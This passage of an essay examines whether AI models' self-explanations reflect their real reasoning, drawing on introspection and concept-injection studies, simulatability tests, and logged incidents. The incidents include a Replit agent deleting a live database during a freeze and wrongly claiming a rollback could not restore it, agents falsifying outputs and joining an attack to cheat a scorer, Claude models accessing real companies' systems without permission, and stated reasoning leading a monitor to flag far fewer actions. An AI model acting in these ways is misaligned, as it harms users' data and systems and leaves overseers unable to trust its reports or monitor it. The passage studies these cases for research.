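3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first case and answer and predicts the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

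They then calculate the *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the NSG is 6/20, or 30%. An NSG of 0 means the explanation does not help, and a negative NSG means it misleads.

On 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, every model's explanations raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG was 35.6%, and even a perfect predictor could have reached only 77.8%.

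The researchers also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different model family that had given the same answer. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Models' own explanations did better in all five families:

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
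| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The advantage is statistically solid but small, since the outsiders' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged access. Another possibility is that a model explains its answer by deciding the case again. Its explanation would then reflect its usual criteria, which also govern its answer to the next case, without containing anything about how it reached the first answer. (Whether models can read their own earlier internal states requires other evidence.)

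The average also includes some bad failures. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average NSG on such moral dilemmas was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes cases.

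The timing of an explanation may also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about a passage, then had GPT-5 mini predict their answers to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24.

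But much of the benefit of the step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predictions about Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions about the other models. Hong and Roth also altered the text to find which sentence had most influenced the answer, then told the predictor which one it was. This raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, so knowing that sentence helped the predictor considerably more than the model's after-the-fact explanation did.

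### Reports that follow the wording around them

Another approach is to change how something is described without changing the facts. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) gave four leading models of 2025 an impossible task. They had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and they rated their own strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They also had a tool that supposedly reset their "internal processing state", but it only returned a message saying the reset was complete.

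After using the tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although none of them completed the task. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in all four models. In two of them, the effect persisted even when the instructions called such language cosmetic and told the models to report only on their progress.

Szeider tested reports about a present state, and reports about the reason for a decision may behave differently. The ratings were also not clearly mistaken, because the models had been told that their state was reset and may have treated that as true. But then the ratings followed a false statement in the context, much as people's explanations followed a switched photograph.

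Fluent self-criticism is no better a sign of reliability. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three short handwritten texts to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's text was the most formal. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, compared with 33% expected from guessing, yet its average confidence was 88%. Lee then revealed the answers and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek's explanations contained "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model's.

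Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not track the quality of its judgement. The evidence is essentially one model and three texts, and it does not show that the diagnosis was false. DeepSeek probably did rely on stereotypes, in which case its explanation was right about the cause and the model was just bad at the task. But it wrote the explanation after learning the right answers, and an outsider with the same information could easily have written it too.

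### What would count as explaining a decision

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. The paper is about models that explain human decisions, but the distinction applies equally to models that explain their own. A model could predict a choice from general patterns and then add a fluent rationale without identifying what led to the choice.

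Wang would credit a model with an explanation only if researchers meet four conditions. They must say exactly what the account is supposed to explain, rule out weaker systems that could pass the same test, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to what they tested. Mayne and colleagues partly meet the second condition by comparing each explanation with an outsider's. But they measure how a model tends to decide similar cases, which can't establish why it made one particular decision.

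For the parser agent, a suitable test would combine two of the designs above. The agent would explain its choice, and a different model would explain it from the same record. Predictors would then use each account to forecast what the agent does in reruns where A passes the test, the template uses A, or the licences differ. If the agent's account led to no better forecasts than the other model's, there would be no reason to treat it as more than a reading of the record.

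## Looking inside the model for access to its earlier states

In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, models' explanations predicted their own later choices slightly better than other models' explanations did. The models may have consulted something besides the text when explaining themselves, but they would have had the same advantage if they had decided the case again. To distinguish between these two possibilities, researchers have to examine the model's internal states and sometimes alter them.

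### What carries over from a decision to its explanation

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its *activations*, and the model uses the last layer's activations to choose the next token. If a user asks why the model chose parser B, the model runs this process for each token of its reply, but it doesn't replay the computation that led to B.

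People often conclude that a chatbot can't know why it wrote something. They argue that only the text of the conversation survives from one message to the next, so an explanation can match the original reasoning only by coincidence.

The usual reply is that a model writing an explanation uses its activations at earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. The software often keeps these activations in a cache. If it doesn't, processing the same text again with the same weights rebuilds them, because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The states that led to B are therefore available while the whole text is still in the context.

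But the model may make little use of its earlier states. Each layer can draw only on what the layers below it computed at earlier tokens, so anything computed near the top of the stack has few layers left to process it further. Training may not help either, since an explanation can earn approval by sounding like one a person would give, even if it doesn't match the computation.

Even this limited privileged access to a decision is possible only while the original text is still in the context. If the software drops the model's working text, the activations at those tokens are lost too. When the model processes the shortened conversation, it computes new activations for its old answer without the reasoning that led to it. A new session starts with only the notes. In the parser example, the user asks several sessions after the decision, so no internal trace of it is left and the model can only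 read the record.

### Planting a word, then planting the intention to say it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models use their earlier states when they judge their own output. The method is *concept injection*, which changes a model's activations without changing the text. To obtain a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

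concept vector = activations for the word − average activations for other words

Adding this vector to the activations at another point in a conversation pushes the model's internal state towards bread. The experimenter knows which concept was added, so they can check the model's report against it.

The planted-word experiment has four steps:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to name the word that comes to mind.
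2. Lindsey replaces its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically disowns the word, which is correct.
4. Lindsey runs the same conversation again but injects the concept of bread at the tokens of the sentence, before the planted word. The model now becomes more likely to say that it meant the word, and it explains why the word came to mind.

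Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and planted words. As a control, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept to test whether any disturbance would make the model accept the word. Injecting the planted word's concept after the word, in the question about it, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the models could still copy out the sentence correctly. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models in the study, and many of the others showed it to some degree.

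The text was identical with and without the injection, so a reader of the transcript could not have known when to change the answer. The model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. This is privileged access, although it isn't clear exactly what information the model used. It may have compared the planted word with a stored prediction of what it was about to say. It may also have recomputed which word would suit the sentence, using activations that the injection had shifted towards "bread". Lindsey describes these as two ends of a spectrum.

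The model's explanation for the word was a confabulation. The experimenter had inserted both the word and the concept of bread, but the model gave a reason of its own. In one example the reason was plausible and the model stated it confidently, while in the bread example it was so strange that the model backed away from it.

The experiment resembles the trick with the switched photographs, except that Lindsey altered the internal trace of a choice as well as the written one. When the model accepted "bread", it was relying on a false internal state, much as people who accepted the wrong photograph were relying on a false record. A model's account can therefore depend on its earlier states and still be wrong.

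### Reporting an injected concept

Lindsey also told models that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asked whether they detected one. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. In one successful trial, Opus 4.1 received a vector for text in capital letters and said that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It said so before the injection had affected its wording, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own reply.

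To count such a report as introspection, Lindsey requires four things:

- **Accuracy.** The description of the state is true.
- **Grounding.** A different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** The model did not work out its state by reading its own output.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registered the state internally before describing it, instead of merely having an urge to say the word.

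The experiments give only indirect evidence for the last of these, and they do not establish that the rest of a report is true. For example, Opus 4.1 called the shouting concept "overly intense", a detail that may have come from the wording of the prompt.

Models still usually fail, and injection creates a situation that they do not encounter in training or ordinary use. Results also depend on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Lindsey suspects that several narrow mechanisms are involved, partly because the planted-word effect peaked slightly over halfway through the model's layers and the injected-thought effect peaked about two thirds of the way through.

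### Noticing a disturbance and guessing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection was far more common than correct naming:

| | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming at any layer |
|---|---|---|
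| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

The models often gave the same wrong answer. When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Apple was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should be close to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this view, the models sometimes name the correct concept because the injection itself makes them more likely to talk about it.

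Two further experiments support this. Putting the concept's name in the model's earlier reply, where the model could read it, improved naming more than detection. When the injection stopped before the model began its answer, the model named the concept correctly much less often. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because in both cases a real signal comes with a made-up story about its content.

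Even the detection rates need careful interpretation. At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. At one setting where they reported injections in themselves more often, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, but some of those answers probably reflect a tendency to agree with questions of this kind.

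Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, came closer to testing memory. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model could answer correctly only by using the activations left over from that first exchange. At first it almost always denied the injection. Its average probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When the model was given a document explaining how a model might read its earlier states, those averages rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one.

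The document's explanation may have mattered less than this suggests. When the question asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text of the same length produced 84% accuracy, as high as any useful document did. Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. With Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Asking a model to look inward may therefore make its reports better or worse, depending on the model.

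Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a list of nine concepts and tested whether activations in layers near the end of the model identified the right one. They did so 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. These figures are from the best of 24 combinations of prompts. They show more access to content than was found by Lederman and Mahowald, who object that such a test can't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more inclined to say it. The signal weakened sharply in the last two or three layers, so the model's answers contained less information than its earlier activations did.

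Models can also mistake the source of what they detect. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (*Did I See It or Think It?*, 2026) injected concepts into six models that process both images and text. Only Gemma-3-27B reliably identified them, doing so in 35% of trials with a blank grey image. The rate was 3% when the prompt instead asked for the first word that came to mind, and also 3% when the image showed an unrelated object. With a stronger injection, the model reported seeing the concept in the image in 51% of trials. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures, such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog. In the main test, the injection continued while the model wrote its report, so these results concern its current state, not its memory. But they do show it confusing injected thoughts with image content, even though the prompt said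 that an injected thought was separate from the image.

### Training models to describe their own computations

Perhaps models are poor at reporting on themselves because they haven't been trained to do it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For example, if a pattern of activations appears at the words Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good description is "city names". The example descriptions used for training, tens of thousands of them, came from existing interpretability tools.

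The table compares the trained models on two scores, each with a maximum of 100. The first is how closely a description agreed with a reference description, according to a judge model. The second is how well descriptions predicted where similar activations would occur, tested on a kind of activation not used in training.

| Model that describes Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with reference | Prediction of activations |
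|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B described itself better than a much larger 70B model described it, which Li and colleagues interpret as privileged access. But its close relatives described it about as well, so the advantage seems to come more from similarity than from being the same model. Part of the advantage also comes from the format of the activations. The 70B model needed a learned translation of them, and preparing that translation beforehand raised its first score from 63.9 to 74.1.

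Li and colleagues found a similar advantage on two other tasks. In the one closer to explaining a decision, the model had to predict whether its answer would change if someone removed part of the question, such as a hint. A parser agent with this training might be able to say whether it would still choose B without the crash in the log. That would be useful, but the agent could accurately predict the result of a rerun without any memory of the first run.

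Lindsey describes a related result by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. The model could then report those weights without seeing any of its choices. So a model can have some information about how it tends to decide. This information is stored in its parameters, so unlike activations it would survive into a new session, but it concerns a general rule and not what happened on one occasion.

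### Reading activations with another model

Another approach uses a second model to translate the first model's activations into text, rather than relying on the first model's own account. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes several such tools. One of them, LatentQA, trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. A user could then give the trained model activations from when the first model made a decision and ask what the first model was trying to do.

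The translator can get the right answer without decoding any reasoning, though. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so the translator may reconstruct that text and infer an explanation from it. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies have found this failure to be severe and common in existing tools. Given activations from the parser session, such a tool might recover the log entry about the crash and report that the agent rejected A for lack of memory. A person could infer the same thing from the log, but the tool's explanation would appear to come from the agent's reasoning.

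Simpler tools, such as *probes*, have a related problem. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may never have used it. For example, a probe could show that the agent's activations contained information about the crash when it chose B, but this would be expected if the log was in the context, whether or not the crash affected the choice.

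Barez and colleagues regard models' self-reports as relatively weak evidence, useful for suggesting explanations to test with other methods. Besides removing the stated cause and rewording the question, they recommend checking whether other interpretability methods agree with the report and whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

They also warn that a report cannot establish that something had no influence. If an agent says that the user's template played no part in what it chose, the template may still have influenced the choice.

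### When there was no choice to remember

Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". After some questions, the user asks for the number and the model says 7. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that this answer doesn't show that the model had picked 7 at the start, and calls the mistake of assuming it did *deferred commitment*.

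The argument works because the text so far determines a model's state. If someone plays the game many times with identical text up to the final question, the model's state at that point is identical too. If it then says 7 in one game and 3 in another, the difference must have arisen as it answered, because its state was the same in both games until then.

Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the models were told to choose secretly among ten options, their later answers were spread over all ten. They could report a choice reliably when there was one. When the context instead contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability, and when asked for the value behind the number, they were right in all 160 cases.

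The models' reasons followed the same pattern. After a randomly sampled choice appeared in the text, the models gave explanations that fitted it. When the context had already supplied both a choice and a reason, they recovered the supplied reason. When asked repeatedly about a secret choice, they also changed their answers only if no choice existed. Earlier researchers had interpreted such changes as shifts in the model's beliefs.

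The argument rules out a particular choice in each game, but not a preference that is the same in every game. For example, a model's state could contain a preference for 7 from the start. A model that writes "I'll take 7" in its working text has also made a real choice, which it can report as long as the text remains.

This matters most for close decisions, where chance may have settled the choice between parsers A and B. If it did, even full access to the agent's earlier states would not give the user a true reason for the choice. If the log had instead made B almost certain, the choice would have a reason, and the question would be whether the agent's explanation draws on it.

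### A standard that a claim of access could fail

Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a test for that question in *What Would Falsify It?* and applies it to a case with a known cause, a planted hint that attributed a wrong answer to a domain expert. The hint made three small models give the wrong answer more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations mentioned it as the reason in at most 6.4% of cases.

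The silence doesn't settle whether the cue affected the explanation. The model may have built its explanation from the answer alone, or the cue may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. Researchers who look inside for an answer usually offer one of three kinds of evidence, and Eftekharizadeh paired each with a control that could undermine it:

| Evidence that seems to show access | Other possible cause | Control | Result |
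|---|---|---|---|
| A few components of the model carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any text | Random components of the same kind | Difference too small to pass |
| Copying activations from the decision into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue | Almost the same change (0.194 and 0.189) |
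| A direction in the activations reveals which option the cue named | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled labels | No clear pass in any model |

The general rule is to count only the effect that remains after subtracting a matched control:

specific effect = effect of an edit aimed at the cue − effect of a similar edit with no information about the cue

For the third kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh set the pass conditions in advance. The edit aimed at the cue must have a clear effect, the control must reproduce less than half of that effect even at the upper end of the margin of error, and the control's effect must be close to zero.

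The result for Llama-3.2-3B shows why the choice of control matters. The researcher could predict the cue almost perfectly from the model's activations, and erasing that information clearly changed the explanation, more than erasing a random direction did. This would normally count as good evidence, but erasing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The effect was also only 0.28% of what changing the cue itself would do.

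A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the conditions in one of two tests. However, the edit aimed at the cue was about three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other, which could explain its greater effect. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem, rather than changing the rules afterwards.

Under this standard, a failed test means only that nobody has established access by the route tested. The explanation might still depend on the cue through other components or in a form that the edits missed. The models were also small (roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters), and Lindsey found the strongest effects in the most capable models.

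Lindsey's planted-word experiment comes closer to meeting the standard. When comparing models, Lindsey measured the effect of injecting the matching concept against that of injecting nothing or an unrelated concept, whichever made the test harder to pass. The matching concept still had more effect, which is good evidence that some models consult their earlier states to judge whether they meant a word. It is not evidence that they can recover why they chose a word, and the reasons they gave for the planted words were false.

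## Explanations by deployed agents, checked against logs

Users of deployed agents can rarely examine a model's activations or rerun a decision hundreds of times, but they can sometimes prove part of an explanation false by checking a log or testing a product.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent from Replit that builds programs from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands, violated his instructions and panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not recover the data.

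The rollback worked. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called it impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback covers database changes.

The published material doesn't establish whether the agent invented its claim about the rollback or misread something. That depends on what was in its context. If it never opened the documentation, it may have relied on general knowledge, since restoring code often leaves a database unchanged. If the documentation was in its context, it misread or ignored the relevant line. Nobody has shown that the agent had the correct information, let alone that it meant to deceive, although LatestLY called the claim a lie in its headline.

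The agent's claim that it panicked is even harder to check, because no log of commands could show panic. A full log could show whether the queries came back empty just before the deletion, which would at least support a connection between the two, but The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Panic is also an explanation a person might give after such a mistake. The agent said that it had destroyed "months of work", although The Stack describes the project as swiftly created. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent confessed "when pushed", so Lemkin's questions may have shaped the confession.

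The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident database, contains a machine-written assessment that the deletion led to "permanent data loss". Anyone who checked the agent's false claim against that entry would wrongly conclude that the claim was true.

Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent. This is good advice when the agent makes a claim about a rollback, because the user can test the claim by trying one, but challenging the agent about its panic would only have produced more explanation.

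### One denial in 88 calls

In August 2026, a developer told a language-model system with an external memory that they had completed an AI safety course, and added that the system might not know this. The system replied that it hadn't known, because it had no memory of conversations before the current session.

The developer's software stores the full text of every request to the model, so the developer could look up what the model had received. The context included a message from six days earlier in which the developer had mentioned finishing the course. A label marked the message as coming from a previous conversation, and two other requests in the preceding 15 minutes had also included it.

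The reply was an abstention, and it was right in the narrow sense that the model itself retains nothing between calls. But it also included the claim that everything the developer was telling the model was new, which the log shows was false.

The log can't show why this happened. The model may have overlooked the memories at the end of a long context, not counted retrieved text as remembering, or produced a stock phrase prompted by the developer's remark. The developer also considered deliberate concealment but had the least evidence for it. Twenty hours later, the same system brought up its retrieved memories without being asked and said that it and the developer had discussed them before, so it could use them at least some of the time.

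Some of these explanations make different predictions. If the model doesn't regard the retrieved text as its own memory, renaming that part of the context should change the answer. If the model overlooks the text, moving the text should change the answer. The developer had not found a way to test both changes without mixing up their effects.

To find out how common such denials were, the developer searched for typical phrases in 88 calls that contained memories. The search found two matches, one of them a false alarm. That leaves one denial in 88 calls, or 1.1%, but with so few calls the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 6%. The search may also have missed denials that were worded differently.

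Earlier that day, a component monitoring the system had recorded a refusal that never happened. The system treated the false record as its own memory and added details to it, much as agents in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment adopted false claims from summaries. The stored text of a call is therefore a better check than a log describing what the agent did, because the description may be wrong.

### Why cases say little about rates

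People post about agents that delete databases but seldom about agents that correctly explain a routine edit, so the Replit case doesn't show how often that agent's explanations were right. Larger collections have the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of sessions in which an incident could have occurred, and most of these incidents were not tests of explanations.

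Public reports also tend to lack the agent's original reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal for investigating such cases, notes that public data omits an agent's chain of thought and browser history, which may be sensitive. Outsiders can then check what the agent did, as with the egg order, but can rarely check why. METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts and be able to run the models involved.

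*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry that came closer to this. METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents, many of which had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They took the agents' reasons from the chain of thought written at the time, not from later interviews. The most common reason for joining was to learn how an automatic scorer worked in order to cheat it. However, more than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had falsified. The ones the investigators found were easy to notice, but an investigator can't simply assume that a transcript is independent of the agent it describes.

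### How Anthropic revised its diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

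That conclusion relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet simulated. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. For its new assessment, staff read the chain of thought, cut transcripts off at chosen points and questioned the model there, edited transcripts and let the model continue from the edited version, and used tools that translate activations into words.

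The models' answers depended on how and when staff asked. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told its answer was a private note. Late in the session it almost never acknowledged any real-world impact, but after a compaction it did so about 40% of the time. In 75% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.7 said it had permission to access a real company's system. When staff then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, it always conceded that it had no such permission.

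Edited transcripts gave Anthropic a way to test the stated reasons without asking the models about them:

| Model and its stated view | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the systems are simulated | Added signs that they are real | Said they might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5: the systems are simulated | Added a plain statement that a system is on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated alternative |
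| Opus 4.7: the company is real but part of the exercise | Added a record of a long-established business | Engaged with the company's system in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7: the company is real but part of the exercise | Added a notice that access is not permitted | Engaged with it in 23% of replays, almost always only to read |

Opus 4.7's behaviour fits its stated view. It already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behaviour, but evidence about permission did. The first edit changed how Mythos 5 described its situation but not how it acted, which suggests that the stated belief influenced its actions less than its reasoning implied.

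The plain statement complicates this, because it did stop the original plan. Perhaps Mythos 5 needed certainty before it would change course. The statement's position in the context may also have mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic also showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each output from the incident in isolation. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident clearly judged about 1% to be. This is good evidence that the model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the separate instances had to answer a direct question and the model often didn't comment on whether the systems were real during the incident.

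The third model, an unreleased research model, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, which the July post treated as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when the company's name was fictitious, and always did when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real. Recognising that the company was real was therefore probably a genuine reason for stopping, but the model had been unlikely to act on the evidence it had. A reader of the original transcript could have identified the reason and still badly overestimated how reliably it would make the model stop.

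When staff suggested to this model that its reading of the evidence had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time. The question was leading, so the agreement is weak evidence. A more informative result is that separate instances judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

The tools that read activations gave the weakest evidence. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, one tool produced text indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic says only that this "weakly suggests" a mismatch, because the tool can confabulate. In other cases the tool's output described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but this may only refer to the argument the model was writing.

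Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, even though both depend on the model having access to its reasons and reporting them honestly. Language models graded many of the results, so Anthropic puts more weight on differences between conditions than on individual percentages. Anthropic was investigating its own models, but it released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

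The stated reasons also misled an automatic monitor. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Monitors may therefore work better if they judge an agent's actions before reading its explanation.

### Reasons written before the action

An agent can make later checks easier by recording its reasons as it works. The Epistemic Agent, an experimental coding agent, must give a type and a free-text reason for each command before running it. It chooses the type from seven options, including "collect-info" for looking something up, "change-state" for a lasting change and "revert" for undoing a change that proved wrong. The software rejects reasons shorter than 20 characters, and if the type is "test-hypothesis", the reason must state a belief and what would refute it. A journal stores the type, reason, command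 and outcome together.

In the parser example, the agent would have had to write something like "Switch to B because A ran out of memory on the 2 GB file" before it made the commit. Months later, a user could compare this entry with the commit and the agent's latest account. If the account also mentioned the licence, the user would see that the agent had not given that reason at the time. The fixed types also allow some automatic checks. If an agent labels a command "collect-info" but the command deletes a file, software can detect the contradiction without understanding the task.

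The journal can also show an agent's mistaken belief. In one test, an agent wrote that a summary should count four customers, although its instructions specified seven. The journal contained this mistake before the final check failed, and a list of commands would not have revealed it.

Still, a reason written beforehand may not be the actual reason for the decision. For example, the agent might pick B because of the user's template but record the crash as its reason. Since the field is required, the agent also has to give a reason when its choice was random. Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning before each action, and its actions hardly changed when new evidence made it doubt that the systems were simulated.

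The format could at least allow "no particular reason" as an answer, so that an agent doesn't have to invent one. Having to write a reason may also change what the agent does, such as by making it reconsider. The published demonstration covers two small tasks, with 8 and 15 commands. It shows that an agent can fill in the fields, but not whether the reasons are true. Testing the entry about parser A would still require rerunning the decision without the crash.
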